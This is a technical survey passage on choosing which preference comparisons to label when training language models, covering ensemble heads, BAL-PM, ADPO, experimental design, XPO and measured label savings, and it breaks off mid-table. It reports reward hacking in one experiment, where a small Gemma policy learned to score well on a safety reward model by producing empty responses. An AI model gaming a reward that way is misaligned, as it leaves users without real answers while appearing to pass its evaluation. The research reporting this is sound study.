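Sending people only the comparisons that look uncertain can miss mistakes an AI judge makes consistently, because a reward model trained on the judge's labels will learn those mistakes as a general rule. For example, if the judge prefers longer responses even when the extra length adds nothing, the reward model will give longer responses higher scores. The score gaps between preferred and rejected responses will then be large and positive, and RLTHF will accept the wrong labels. Ensembles can miss errors in much the same way when their members start from the same pretrained model and make the same mistake.

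Xu and colleagues check for this before trusting the judge by showing people a sample of the pairs on which the judge appears most reliable. The sample is less than 0.1% of the data, or at most about 160 of the 161,000 Anthropic comparisons. It would expose a judge that had misunderstood the task. But if a bias towards length made the judge wrong on 3% of the trusted pairs, the sample would contain only about five such errors, too few to distinguish from ordinary disagreement among raters.

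A random sample of 2,000 trusted pairs would contain about 60, which might be enough for someone to notice what those 60 had in common. At $2 per pair, the sample would cost $4,000.

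## How do recent methods select comparisons for language models?

Information gain, variance and the value of information all require an estimate of the reward model's uncertainty, which nobody can compute exactly for a model with billions of parameters. Since 2024, researchers have tried three approaches. Some estimate the uncertainty with several small reward models that share one large language model, or take a rough estimate from the policy itself. Some use formulas from experimental design, the branch of statistics for choosing which measurements to take. Others change the policy's training so that it writes responses that might be better than the labels so far suggest.

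### Ten small heads on one large model

Gleave and Irving fine-tuned a separate copy of the whole language model for each member of their ensemble. In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) used a single copy of Google's Gemini Nano and left it unchanged. The model converts a prompt and a response into an embedding, a list of numbers from its last layer. Ten small networks, called heads, each turn this embedding into a score. A head has only two hidden layers of 128 units, so running all ten adds little to the computation needed to process the text once.

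Together, the ten heads form a simple epistemic neural network. Such a network takes an extra input z, the epistemic index, and gives prompt x and response y a score r(x, y | z). Each value of z defines a different reward function, so drawing z at random shows how much the score could vary given the labels so far. Here z is a number from 1 to 10 that selects the head.

All ten heads learn from the same labels, so they could easily end up giving the same scores. To prevent this, Dwaracherla and colleagues start each head with different random parameters and penalise it for moving away from them. Labels that clearly determine a score outweigh the penalty, so the heads give similar scores, but when the labels provide little information about a response, the heads keep their original differences. The penalty weakens as more labels come in.

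One round of collection works as follows:

1. The program draws 32 prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness dataset.
2. Gemini Nano writes 100 responses to each prompt.
3. A selection rule uses the heads' scores to pick two of the 100.
4. A simulated rater, built on the larger Gemini Pro, chooses between them.
5. The program adds the 32 new labels to its store, which holds the latest 3,200, and trains all the heads on random samples from it.

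The language model that writes the responses stays fixed. The finished system generates 100 responses and outputs the one that the heads score highest. This replaces a policy update and takes far less computation, but all the candidates come from the starting model.

### Double Thompson sampling

Dwaracherla and colleagues tried two selection rules that use differences between the heads' predictions. The first picks the pair with the highest variance in predicted preference, as Christiano and colleagues did in 2017. The second, double Thompson sampling, draws a head at random and takes the response that head scores highest, then does the same with another head. If both heads score the same response highest, it keeps drawing, up to 30 times. If no draw gives a different response, it picks the second response at random.

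The two rules can ask very different questions. Suppose, for example, that four heads score four responses to a prompt:

| Response | Head 1 | Head 2 | Head 3 | Head 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| **B** | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| **C** | 1 | 1 | −3 | −3 |
| **D** | −3 | −3 | 1 | 1 |

The heads' predictions differ most for C and D. Two heads give C a 98% chance of beating D and the other two give it 2%, so the variance is 0.23, compared with 0.05 for A and B. The variance rule therefore selects C and D, even though no head ranks either response first and the finished system would output neither. Double Thompson sampling always selects A and B, because every head ranks one of those two first.

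This method applies the idea behind the value of information without the heavy computation. It compares a response only if some plausible reward function ranks it first, which is when a label could change the system's output. Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that their variance rule learned quickly at first but later fell behind because it lacks this restriction.

One prompt illustrates what uncertainty estimates contribute. The simulated rater preferred one of two responses 57.5% of the time. A reward model without uncertainty estimates came to score the other response higher, and this error was never corrected. The epistemic network's prediction was also wrong at times, but its margin of error always included the right answer, and the prediction eventually became correct.

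### Checking the uncertainty estimates

Gleave and Irving's ensemble predicted individual answers well but did not identify where more data would improve it. Dwaracherla and colleagues therefore tested their heads on predictions of several answers at once. Suppose half the models in an ensemble give a 0.9 probability that a rater will prefer the first of two responses, and half give 0.1. Their average is 0.5, so on one answer the ensemble is only as accurate as a single model that predicts 0.5. But if the rater answers two similar questions, the single model gives a 50% chance that the answers match, while the ensemble gives 82%, because each of its models predicts the same strong preference both times. Joint predictions thus distinguish a lack of knowledge about a preference from a preference that is evenly split.

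After 40,000 labels, the epistemic network and a single reward model were about equally accurate on individual answers, but the epistemic network was much better on joint ones. The test used simulated preferences, so it doesn't show that the estimates would be as good for real people's preferences. The heads also use the same frozen embedding, so they may make the same mistakes, as Gleave and Irving suspected their copies did. Dwaracherla and colleagues expect that adjusting more of the language model would improve performance, but leave open how to do this while still estimating uncertainty. In 2026, Asghari and colleagues combined an epistemic network with a policy that learns while labels are being collected.

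### Batches that repeat themselves

Dwaracherla and colleagues drew their prompts at random and chose only the responses. In *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, Melo, Tigas and colleagues presented BAL-PM, which chooses prompts and responses together from a fixed pool. They mainly used the Reddit summaries on which Gleave and Irving had found no benefit from active selection.

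Melo and colleagues attribute part of the problem to redundancy within batches. The Reddit pool has roughly 14,000 distinct prompts for more than 90,000 comparisons, and comparisons that share a prompt tend to get high scores together. In batches selected by information gain alone, only about 70% of the prompts were distinct.

BAL-PM adds a second term to the score:

score = information gain + β × prompt bonus

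The information gain comes from an ensemble of small networks on top of a frozen language model, much like the ten heads. The weight β controls how much variety matters. The bonus depends only on the prompt. Every prompt's embedding is a point in a space of d dimensions, and D is twice the distance from that point to its k-th nearest neighbour in the whole pool. Let n be the number of prompts already selected within that neighbourhood. Then

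prompt bonus = log D − ψ(n + 1) / d

where ψ is the digamma function, which grows roughly like a logarithm. The first selected neighbour lowers the bonus by 1/d, the second by half as much and the third by a third as much. A prompt therefore has a high bonus if it lies in a sparse part of the pool and BAL-PM has picked nothing like it. The formula comes from a method for estimating entropy, so adding the prompt with the highest bonus makes the selected prompts as spread out as possible.

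BAL-PM fills a batch by picking the comparison with the highest score, raising n for the neighbouring prompts, and picking again. It recalculates the information gain only after people have labelled the batch and it has retrained the ensemble from scratch. The distances never change, so it computes them once. Computing them once and using frozen embeddings let Melo and colleagues run the method with a base model of 140 billion parameters on a single graphics processor.

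Nearly all of BAL-PM's batches contained only distinct prompts until new prompts began to run out. Random selection rarely repeated a prompt within a batch but often repeated prompts from earlier batches, because it ignores previous choices.

BAL-PM's bonus favours prompts that differ from the rest of the pool, the opposite of Settles and Craven's remedy for outliers. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that nonsensical prompts could therefore get high scores if their embeddings are scattered. They compare this to the "noisy TV" problem in reinforcement learning, where an agent rewarded for seeing new things keeps watching static on a television. A curated set of Reddit posts contains little nonsense, but prompts from a public chatbot would need filtering first.

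### Opposite uses of the policy's own scores

A developer who uses DPO may have no separate reward model to attach heads to. But DPO already gives each response a score, called the implicit reward, by comparing the response's probability under the policy with its probability under the starting model. The gap between two responses' implicit rewards gives the policy's prediction of which one the rater will choose. Two methods select pairs to label by the size of this gap, one taking the largest gaps and the other the smallest.

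In *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024), Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues start with a large random batch of prompts and estimate the policy's entropy on each, meaning how unpredictable its response is. They keep the prompts with the highest entropy and have the current policy write two responses to each. A judge then labels the pairs with the largest gaps in implicit reward between the two responses. After each round, they retrain from the starting model on all the labels collected so far.

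Muldrew and colleagues want to find the policy's confident mistakes because these produce the largest DPO updates. The strength of an update is proportional to the probability that the policy gave to the answer the judge rejected. With a gap of 3, the policy gives the answer it favours a 95% chance, so the strength is 0.05 if the judge agrees and 0.95 if the judge disagrees.

Whether that is a good use of labels depends on how common such mistakes are. Updates from labels that agree and disagree with the policy partly cancel, leaving an average equal to the difference between the policy's predicted probability and the true one. If the policy predicts that judges will choose its favourite 95% of the time and they do, the average is zero and 19 of every 20 labels change very little. If they choose it only 60% of the time, the average is 0.35 in the direction of the correction. Muldrew and colleagues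 expect the method to help early in training, when the policy's preferences are still often wrong. In the first round, though, the policy is identical to the starting model, so every gap is zero and only the choice of prompts matters.

The entropy score also tends to be higher for prompts that call for long answers, because Muldrew and colleagues add up the surprise of every token without dividing by the response's length. A request for a poem has high entropy too, because there are many good poems rather than because the policy has a gap in its knowledge.

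Their judge was GPT-4, which gave the same verdict more than 90% of the time when asked twice about 50 pairs. GPT-3.5 did so only about 60% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Consistency matters because a noisy judge will often contradict a correct prediction, and the wrong label causes as strong an update as one that corrects a mistake.

### When to skip a label

Ji, He and Gu (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*, present a method called ADPO that buys labels for the pairs with the smallest gaps. It goes through a dataset of prompts with two responses each and makes a decision about every pair:

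- If the gap is at or below a threshold γ, it requests a label.
- If the gap is above γ, it doesn't. It assumes that the rater would prefer the response with the higher implicit reward, and trains on that as though it were a real label.

In their main experiment, γ was 1.3, which corresponds to a predicted probability of about 79%. Every gap was zero at the start, so the program requested a label for every pair. It skipped only 24 labels in the first 50 training steps, then skipped more as the policy's predictions became more confident. In total, it requested labels for about 16,000 of the dataset's 62,000 pairs.

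The policy still trained on the other pairs, using its own predictions as labels. Ji and colleagues checked these against the dataset and found that about 76% matched. The predictions were useful but slightly overconfident, since the policy gave each one a probability of more than 79%. By the last check, it had trained on about 10,400 wrong labels.

When Ji and colleagues left the skipped pairs out of training instead of using their predicted labels, average benchmark scores fell and ADPO no longer had a clear advantage over ordinary DPO on the full dataset. Much of ADPO's benefit therefore seems to come from the policy learning from its own confident predictions rather than from asking people better questions. A fair test of the selection rule would compare it with choosing the human-labelled pairs at random and applying the same self-labelling.

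Training on a prediction also widens the gap, so the program is less likely to request labels for similar pairs later. If the policy wrongly favors longer answers, this training can increasingly reinforce the error. Muldrew and colleagues' rule would send these pairs to a judge. ADPO also shares uncertainty sampling's weakness of repeatedly requesting labels for true ties.

The threshold γ controls the number of labels only indirectly. Raising it from 0.2 to 4.0 increased the number from 3,200 to 58,000, and a developer can't know in advance which value will fit the budget. Ji and colleagues suggest trying several values on a small part of the data.

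Ji and colleagues derived ADPO from another algorithm, which provably keeps the number of labels below a fixed limit however long training continues. But the original algorithm skips a label when past comparisons already cover the ways in which the two responses differ, while ADPO skips it when the policy predicts a clear winner. ADPO can therefore request a label for a near-tie that past labels have already settled, or skip one when no past label supports the predicted winner. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that their proof does not apply to ADPO.

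### The Fisher information of a comparison

Ji and colleagues' original algorithm uses a measure of coverage from experimental design, which requires describing each response as a list of features, such as the numbers in an embedding. Researchers usually assume that a response's score is a weighted sum of its features, with unknown weights θ. For a comparison between responses A and B, let z be A's features minus B's. The score gap is then θ·z, and p is the Bradley–Terry probability that the rater prefers A.

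Fisher information measures how much the answer is expected to reveal about θ. Set c to 1 if the rater picks A and 0 otherwise. When θ changes slightly, the logarithm of the probability of the observed answer changes at the rate (c − p)z. A high rate means that the answer distinguishes well between slightly different weights. The Fisher information is the average of this rate multiplied by itself. Since the average of (c − p)² is p(1 − p),

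Fisher information = p(1 − p) × z zᵀ

The last part, z zᵀ, is the outer product of z with itself, a square table whose entry in row i and column j is the i-th feature difference times the j-th.

In the formula, the factor p(1 − p) is largest, at 0.25, when the responses are equally good, and falls to 0.05 when the score gap is 3, while the outer product grows with the difference between the responses. Suppose there are two features, accuracy and clarity, and the current estimate gives each a weight of 1. In the table, the size of the information matrix is the sum of its diagonal entries.

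| Pair | Difference in accuracy and clarity | Score gap | p(1 − p) | Size of the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Near-copies** | 0.1, −0.1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.005 |
| **One more accurate, the other clearer** | 2, −2 | 0 | 0.25 | 2.0 |
| **One better in both ways** | 2, 2 | 4 | 0.018 | 0.14 |

Uncertainty sampling can't distinguish the first two pairs, because both have a predicted probability of 0.5. Fisher information gives the second 400 times as much weight. A rater who chooses between an accurate response and a clear one shows how to weigh accuracy against clarity, which applies to many other responses. Any single choice is noisy, but the noise averages out across labels on different pairs with the same trade-off.

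Two responses can be close in score but far apart in features only if their feature differences offset each other. If A differs from B in accuracy alone, a larger difference raises both the outer product and the score gap. The comparison is then most informative at a gap of about 2.4, where the rater picks the better response 92% of the time. This helps explain why *Active Reward Modeling* (2025) recommends pairs with moderate reward differences. Its method balances choosing such pairs against exploring different kinds of responses, and applies these design formulas to the last layer of a neural reward model.

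### Planning a whole batch

Let H be the sum of the information from all comparisons so far, plus a small starting amount so that H can be inverted before any labels exist. The remaining uncertainty about a candidate's score gap is proportional to the square root of zᵀH⁻¹z, which is small if past comparisons covered differences similar to z.

Statisticians have several definitions of the best set of measurements. A D-optimal design minimises the volume of the region of plausible weights, and a G-optimal design minimises the largest uncertainty about any candidate. To approximate a D-optimal design one step at a time, a program can pick the candidate with the highest value of

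p(1 − p) × zᵀH⁻¹z

When the uncertainty is small, the information gain in bits is roughly this value divided by 1.39, so under these assumptions the formula ranks pairs in nearly the same order as information gain would.

However, it lets a collector plan a varied batch in advance, without a separate term for variety such as BAL-PM's. Suppose H starts as the identity matrix, the simplest choice. The trade-off pair in the table then scores 2.0. After the program selects it, an identical pair scores 0.67, then 0.40, then 0.29. After seven copies, the score is lower than the 0.14 for the pair in which one response is better in both ways, so the program selects that pair instead. Calculating these scores requires only the features and a current estimate of θ, not the raters' answers.

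If raters care about something that the features don't describe, the design treats two different responses as equivalent and never asks about the difference. ActiveDPO (2025) doesn't assume that scores are a weighted sum of fixed features. It uses the policy itself as the reward model, so z can be replaced by the gradient of the score gap, which describes how changing each parameter would change the gap. The gradient of a large model has billions of entries, so scoring a candidate this way takes much more computation than reading an embedding. Kveton and colleagues also adapted D-optimal design to DPO in 2025, and Liu, Shi and Sun developed a version in 2024 that accounts for raters' expertise.

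### Settling which response is better

D- and G-optimal designs try to make the estimates precise, whether or not anyone needs the precision. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that a reward model mainly has to get the direction of each preference right. They take a pool of prompts with two responses each, along with the feature differences, and repeat these steps until the label budget runs out:

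1. For every pair, estimate the score gap and a margin of error.
2. Subtract the size of the estimated gap from the margin of error. Zhao and Jun call the result the remaining uncertainty.
3. Request a label for the pair with the highest result.
4. Refit the weights to all the labels.

Suppose one pair of responses has an estimated gap of 3 with a margin of error of 2. The true gap probably lies between 1 and 5, so the better response is clear. Another pair has an estimated gap of 0.2 with a margin of 0.5, so either response could be better. A G-optimal design prioritizes the first pair because its margin is wider. Zhao and Jun's rule subtracts the estimated gap from the margin, which gives −1 for the first pair and 0.3 for the second, so it selects the second.

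Zhao and Jun prove that their method can save many labels in an extreme case, where d pairs have no features in common and a label for one gives no information about the others. One pair has a gap of ε, and the rest have gaps of 1. A G-optimal method needs a number of labels proportional to d/ε², because it measures every pair as precisely as the one with the smallest gap requires. Zhao and Jun's method needs a number proportional to d + 1/ε². With 100 pairs and ε = 0.1, that is 10,000 labels compared with 200, ignoring constants and logarithms.

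But about half of those 200 labels would go to one pair in which raters prefer the better response only 52.5% of the time. Getting that pair wrong would do little harm, because the two responses are almost equally good. A value-of-information calculation would measure the harm of a mistake by the gap between the responses, which the rule doesn't take into account. Zhao and Jun defend their aim by arguing that a reward model should rank all responses correctly, not only identify the best, but they leave open how the reward model's performance affects the policy trained on it. That question matters because more accurate reward models sometimes produced worse policies in Shin and colleagues' robot experiments.

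Their mathematical analysis also assumes that no pair is an exact tie, because no number of labels could settle which response in a tied pair is better. Llama 2's raters marked many pairs as negligibly different, so a practical version would need to stop collecting labels for a pair once the gap between its responses was clearly small.

Zhao and Jun also present a version that plans its labels in rounds and has a stronger guarantee. Each round drops the pairs whose direction is already clear. At the end, it collects a second set of labels for all the pairs it chose, because the formula for the margin of error is valid only if earlier answers didn't influence the choice of pairs. The greedy rule and most other adaptive methods use earlier answers to choose pairs, so their error estimates may be unreliable. A second set of labels would fix this, but few collectors would pay for every label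 twice.

### Writing responses that might be better

All the methods described so far choose from responses that the model has already written, so they cannot find a good response that the model almost never writes. Optimism, an old principle in reinforcement learning, addresses this problem. The agent assumes that uncertain options are as good as the evidence allows, then tries them to find out whether they are.

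Applying the principle to preference training changes how the reward model learns. Among reward functions that fit the labels about equally well, it favours the one under which the best possible policy would earn the most reward. In 2024, Xie and colleagues showed how to do this with a small change to DPO, a method called exploratory preference optimization (XPO).

The extra term follows from the standard objective, which rewards a policy for high-scoring responses and penalises it for moving away from the starting model. The derivation below covers one prompt and uses the notation of Li and Yan's *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*. It writes π_ref for the starting model, r(y) for the reward of response y, and β for the strength of the penalty, which has nothing to do with the β in BAL-PM. Comparisons reveal only differences in reward, so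 the objective also subtracts the average reward of some reference policy, π_cal:

J(π, r) = average of r over π − average of r over π_cal − β × KL(π, π_ref)

The policy that maximises this for a given reward is the one on which DPO relies, where Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1:

π(y) = π_ref(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

Solving for the reward gives

r(y) = β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z

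Now substitute this reward into J. Its average over the policy's own responses is β × KL(π, π_ref) + β log Z, and the first part cancels the penalty. Its average over π_cal also contains β log Z, which cancels the second part. The value of the best policy is therefore

J* = −β × average over π_cal of log(π(y)/π_ref(y))

XPO can be understood as using the starting model as the reference policy. It adds this value to DPO's objective, multiplied by a constant α that controls the degree of optimism. The part that depends only on π_ref never changes, so it drops out, leaving

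maximise: (DPO's fit to the labels) − αβ × average over π_ref of log π(y)

The new term makes responses typical of the starting model less probable, which leaves more probability for others. For example, suppose the starting model writes response A 98% of the time, and B and C 1% each. A policy with these same probabilities gets no bonus. If it writes A 49% of the time, B 50% and C 1%, the bonus is 0.64αβ. The policy therefore starts to write B more often if nobody has compared A with B, but DPO's fit to the labels prevents this shift if raters have already shown that they prefer A.

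XPO also has raters compare a response from the current policy with one from the starting model, which tests whether the unfamiliar response is better. The method needs little extra computation, because it only has to calculate the probability that the policy assigns to some of the starting model's responses.

The drawback is that responses a language model rarely writes are usually bad, so an optimistic policy may show raters many bad answers before finding a good one. The method depends on the reward model generalising, so that a few rejected responses lower the scores of many similar ones.

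### Comparisons that leave the uncertainty in place

The mathematical guarantees for XPO and two similar algorithms, VPO and SELM, assume that raters follow the Bradley–Terry model. Even then, according to Li and Yan, the upper bound on the number of comparisons needed grows exponentially with some properties of the problem. They attribute this to how the algorithms choose pairs. Optimism leads the policy to generate responses whose value relative to the reference policy is uncertain, but the comparisons may not reduce that uncertainty.

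VPO takes both responses from the current policy. Li and Yan's first example has three possible responses. The reference policy mostly gives response 0, which has a reward of 1, while responses 1 and 2 have a reward of 0. If the first comparison leaves out response 0, the other two look promising because nobody knows how they compare with it. The policy then produces almost nothing but responses 1 and 2, so they keep being compared with each other, which gives no information about response 0.

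Li and Yan prove that, with at least 16% probability, the policy remains far from the best one for e^(R/β)/2 rounds, where R is the largest reward the model allows. If R/β is 10, this is about 11,000 rounds. InstructGPT used a β of about 0.02, and with R = 1 this would be about 2.6 × 10²¹ rounds. The example has no prompts and treats the three responses as unrelated, so real training should do better, but more labels alone may not fix the problem.

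Taking one response from the starting model, as XPO does, can instead make it hard to learn which of two good responses is better. Suppose the starting model nearly always writes a bad response with a reward of 0, and two rare responses have rewards of 8 and 6. They would beat the bad one 99.97% and 99.75% of the time, so even hundreds of comparisons with it would hardly show which is better. If a rater compared the two directly, the better one would win 88% of the time. Li and Yan prove a weaker result for this case than for VPO. They show only that, with a probability of at least 1 in 64, the policy stays slightly worse than the best one for a long time.

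Their own algorithm changes both the reference and the pairs. In each round, the current policy becomes the reference for the next optimistic fit, and raters compare one of its responses with one from the previous policy. The current policy favours responses whose value is uncertain relative to the previous policy's, so the comparison addresses that uncertainty. As both policies improve, raters also see fewer comparisons with an obvious winner. Companies that show raters responses from successive versions of a model already do something similar, but without the optimistic fit.

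Li and Yan prove a bound on the total shortfall over T rounds that grows in proportion to T^((β+1)/(β+2)) and doesn't depend exponentially on the other properties of the problem. For a small β, this is close to the square root of T, so halving the average shortfall takes about four times as many comparisons. But the bound also grows with the square of the number of possible responses, which is very large for a language model, and it applies to a problem without prompts. The result therefore supports the choice of pairs but can't be used to predict how many labels a developer would need.

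### What each method selects and computes

| Method | What it selects | What it must compute | Earlier idea it adapts |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Double Thompson sampling (Dwaracherla and colleagues)** | A pair from 100 responses to a random prompt | Scores from ten heads on a frozen model | Query by committee, limited to responses that might be best |
| **BAL-PM (Melo and colleagues)** | A prompt and its pair, from a fixed pool | Predictions of an ensemble, and distances between prompts | Information gain, with a bonus for variety |
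| **Muldrew and colleagues** | Prompts first, then pairs | The policy's entropy and its implicit rewards | Uncertainty sampling for prompts, and its reverse for pairs |
| **ADPO (Ji and colleagues)** | Whether to buy a label for a given pair | The policy's implicit rewards | Uncertainty sampling |
| ***Active Reward Modeling*** | Pairs | Features from the reward model's last layer, and score gaps | Experimental design |
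| **ActiveDPO** | Pairs | Gradients of the policy's implicit rewards | Experimental design |
| **Zhao and Jun** | Pairs from a fixed pool | Estimated score gaps and their margins of error | Experimental design combined with uncertainty sampling |
| **XPO (Xie and colleagues)** | What the policy generates | The policy's probabilities for the starting model's responses | Optimism in reinforcement learning |
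| **Li and Yan** | What the policy generates, and which two policies write the pair | An optimistic reward fit relative to the current policy | Optimism, with comparisons between successive policies |

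## How many labels do the recent methods save?

Estimates from 2026 range from a more than tenfold saving to none. Asghari and colleagues used fewer than 20,000 labels to match offline training on 200,000. Oh and colleagues found no consistent advantage over picking pairs at random. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, got better policies from 5,000 to 10,000 selected pairs than from 60,000 random ones, but only with rules designed to pick pairs with a large difference in quality. A rule designed to pick the most uncertain pairs did worse than random choice.

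The three groups used different baselines and trained their policies differently, so their results conflict less than they seem to. All three got every preference from models and collected no new human labels.

### A hundred reward estimates for each pair

Asghari and colleagues started with a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model that had been trained on example answers but not on preferences. Their simulated rater was a much larger reward model, trained on real human feedback. They also used this simulator to compare the trained policy's responses with the starting model's on 1,000 prompts held back from training. The win rate is the average probability it gave that the trained policy's response would be preferred.

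Their information-directed method estimates uncertainty with an epistemic neural network of 100 members. The language model underneath keeps learning, whereas Dwaracherla and colleagues put ten heads on a frozen one. Each member adds two small networks to the main reward estimate, one with fixed random parameters and one that learns from the labels. As with the ten heads, the members' estimates still differ where the labels leave a score undetermined. The small networks increase the number of parameters by less than 5%.

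For each prompt, the program computes 100 predicted preferences for each of the 120 possible pairs and sends the rater the pair whose predictions have the highest variance. Christiano and colleagues used the same rule in 2017, but with three reward estimates instead of 100.

The paper compares four methods:

| Method | Source of the responses | Pair shown to the rater | Policy updates |
|---|---|---|---|
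| **Offline** | Starting model | Random | Only after all the labels are in |
| **Periodic** | Latest policy, replaced every 25,600 labels | Random | Retraining from the start after every 25,600 labels |
| **Online** | Current policy | Two of sixteen at random | After every 64 labels |
| **Information-directed** | Current policy | Highest variance among sixteen | After every 64 labels |

The tenfold figure compares the last row with the first, so it includes the benefits of both online updating and selection. Comparing the last two rows isolates the effect of selection almost completely. The information-directed method also has a larger reward head, but Asghari and colleagues found that a larger head didn't improve the other methods.

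In the paper's win-rate curves, periodic and online training both do much better than offline training, and information-directed selection does best. Selection therefore helped even though all the candidates came from the current policy. The paper doesn't give the win rates as numbers, so it's hard to say how much of the saving comes from online training and how much from selection.

The savings from online updating and from selection multiply. If plain online training needed 50,000 labels to reach the same win rate, online updating would account for a fourfold saving and selection for a further 2.5-fold saving. If plain online training needed only 24,000, selection would reduce the number of labels by a factor of 1.2. In the earlier example with raters at $2 a label, selection had to reduce it by a factor of about 1.31 to pay for itself, so selection would save money in the first case and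 lose money in the second.

### What else changes with online updating

The online methods differ from the offline one in more than the freshness of the labels. One difference is the affirmative nudge. For each response Y in a pair, the policy update multiplies the gradient of log π(Y) by

signal = p − 1/2 + ε

where p is the reward model's predicted probability that Y beats the other response, and ε is the nudge, a small positive number. Each pair enters the calculation twice, once for each response. If p is 0.6 for one response, it is 0.4 for the other, so the signals without a nudge are +0.1 and −0.1. With an invented ε of 0.02, they become +0.12 and −0.08. Two equally good responses would each get +0.02 instead of nothing. On balance, the policy becomes slightly more likely to write the kind of response it already writes.

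Without the nudge, online training eventually collapsed. A lower learning rate delayed the collapse, and going back to an earlier version of the policy avoided its effects, but both gave lower win rates than the nudge. Asghari and colleagues support the nudge with experiments rather than a theory. One plausible explanation is that making a response less probable does not control which other responses become more probable. Over thousands of updates, some of the probability may move to text worse than anything in the pairs. In a counterexample from Song and colleagues, the policy drifted to a response that nobody had compared. The nudge would counteract that drift.

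The online methods also train the policy on different pairs. The offline method uses random pairs of the policy's own responses, scored by the finished reward model. The online methods use the pair the rater saw and the two responses to the same prompt with the highest and lowest estimated rewards. They then draw 64 more prompts, without asking for labels, and add two pairs with large reward differences for each prompt, so the rater has judged only one in four of the pairs that train the policy.

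The saving from "online updating" therefore includes the effects of fresh labels, frequent updates, the nudge and a different choice of training pairs. A developer could adopt several of these without an uncertainty estimate.

### The comparison with batch collection

Periodic retraining is closer than the offline baseline to what companies have described, such as Meta's weekly batches for Llama 2. But the periodic method, like the offline one, collects its first 25,600 labels on responses from the starting model. The headline comparison is at 20,000 labels, before the periodic method has used any responses from an improved policy.

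Llama 2's first batch had 5,561 comparisons, so a collector working at that pace would have refreshed the model several times by then. Asghari and colleagues note that periodic retraining works better with shorter rounds, but shorter rounds also require more computation. A company that already collects in small batches should expect the information-directed method to cut the labels it needs by less than a factor of ten. The saving depends on the company's batch size, and the experiment tested only one size.

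### The thousandfold projection

Asghari and colleagues also project that their method would match, with 1 million labels, what offline training would achieve with 1 billion. They fitted each method's win rate w after n labels with the curve

w(n) = 1 − 0.5 × (n/a)^(−b)

where a and b are constants estimated separately for each method. A larger b means that the win rate approaches 100% faster.

Setting two such curves equal shows that the number of offline labels needed to match n labels under the information-directed method is proportional to n raised to the ratio of the two values of b. The published figures imply a ratio of about 2.2, since a 50-fold increase in information-directed labels (from 20,000 to 1 million) matches a 5,000-fold increase in offline labels (from 200,000 to 1 billion). The projected saving grows with n because this ratio is above 1. If the true ratio were 1.8, the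 saving at 1 million labels would be about 230-fold instead of 1,000-fold.

The offline data stop at 200,000 labels, so the projection extends the offline curve to 5,000 times that number. It also assumes that both methods would eventually reach a win rate of 100%. The Salt's *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP*, a newsletter review of the paper, accepts that the method saves labels in the simulator but warns that the thousandfold figure comes from fitted curves and that the study depends on a single simulator.

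The measured saving is already large. Asghari and colleagues say that earlier work on active exploration reported two- to fivefold savings on a narrower range of prompts.

### Random choice in online DPO

To isolate the effect of selection, Oh and colleagues compared two methods that differ only in how they choose queries. Both take responses from the current policy, train that policy with online DPO and use the same number of labels.

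The paper's active method is an online version of Muldrew and colleagues' rule, which first favours unpredictable prompts and then pairs with large gaps in implicit reward. The paper calls this uncertainty-based selection, though the second step picks the pairs on which the policy's prediction is most confident.

The researchers used four models with between 1.7 and 7 billion parameters and 10,000 examples for each of three tasks: harmlessness, helpfulness and general instruction-following. The judges ranged from DeBERTa, a small and weak reward model, to GPT-5. In each experiment, the judge that supplied the labels also measured the win rate against the starting model. As a separate check, they recorded the change in average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks. They ran each combination three times.

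Random choice had the higher average win rate in 17 of the 27 combinations of task, judge and model. Many of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs. The table shows some of the combinations, including some with the largest differences.

| Task, judge and model | Win rate, random | Win rate, active | Benchmark change in points, random | Benchmark change in points, active |
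|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmlessness, GPT-5-mini, Qwen3 1.7B** | 85.1% | 66.4% | +0.48 | +0.71 |
| **Instructions, GPT-5, Qwen2.5 7B** | 54.7% | 49.0% | +0.09 | +0.05 |
| **Helpfulness, Skywork, Qwen3 1.7B** | 62.3% | 64.3% | +0.56 | −0.58 |
| **Harmlessness, Beaver, Gemma 2B** | 54.9% | 75.9% | −9.55 | +0.06 |
| **Instructions, DeBERTa, Llama 3.2 3B** | 80.7% | 43.9% | +1.11 | −9.42 |

With judges from the GPT-5 family, the strongest used, random choice beat this selection rule in all six comparisons. On instruction-following, the actively trained model hardly differed from its starting point, with win rates between 49% and 52% across the three GPT-5 judges.

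The fourth row shows the main case in which selection helped. Beaver is a reward model for safety, and the small Gemma model sometimes learned to score well on it by giving empty responses. In one such run, the average response shrank from 206 to 59 characters after 200 training steps, and from step 500 all 16 sampled responses were empty. The judge still preferred this policy to the starting model more than 70% of the time.

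Oh and colleagues suggest that active selection may make training more stable in fragile models, but the evidence is thin. The average of −9.55 has a spread of 15.90 points, which is consistent with one collapsed run and two nearly normal ones. One collapse in three runs, compared with none in three, could easily be chance. The last row shows the opposite pattern, with a large average loss under active selection and none under random choice.

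Selection also took about 20.2 times as long, at 180.93 seconds for each cycle of querying and updating compared with 8.95, because the program has to generate a pool of candidates and then run the policy again to score them. The extra time matters when an AI judge supplies the labels for almost nothing, but it may not matter when people supply them. If a processor costs $3 an hour, the extra 172 seconds cost about 14 cents, far less than a batch of human comparisons.

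Selection can also reduce computation. *Data-efficient Online Training for Direct Alignment in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports cutting the computation for this kind of training to a third by choosing a small subset of the questions and generating responses only for those. That figure measures processor time, not human labels.

### Pairs with a large difference in quality

Melikidze and colleagues collected responses to about 60,000 UltraFeedback prompts from 30 open models in 12 families, ranging from 0.5 to 671 billion parameters. For each prompt, a selection rule picked two of the 30 responses. An AI judge, the 235-billion-parameter Qwen 3, scored each response from 1 to 5 on truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and instruction-following, and the one with the higher average counted as better.

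Several of their rules use an epistemic neural network with 20 heads. The average of the heads' scores is the estimated reward, and their spread gives a range of plausible values. A made-up example with five responses shows how differently the rules can use the same ranges.

| Response | Estimated reward | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
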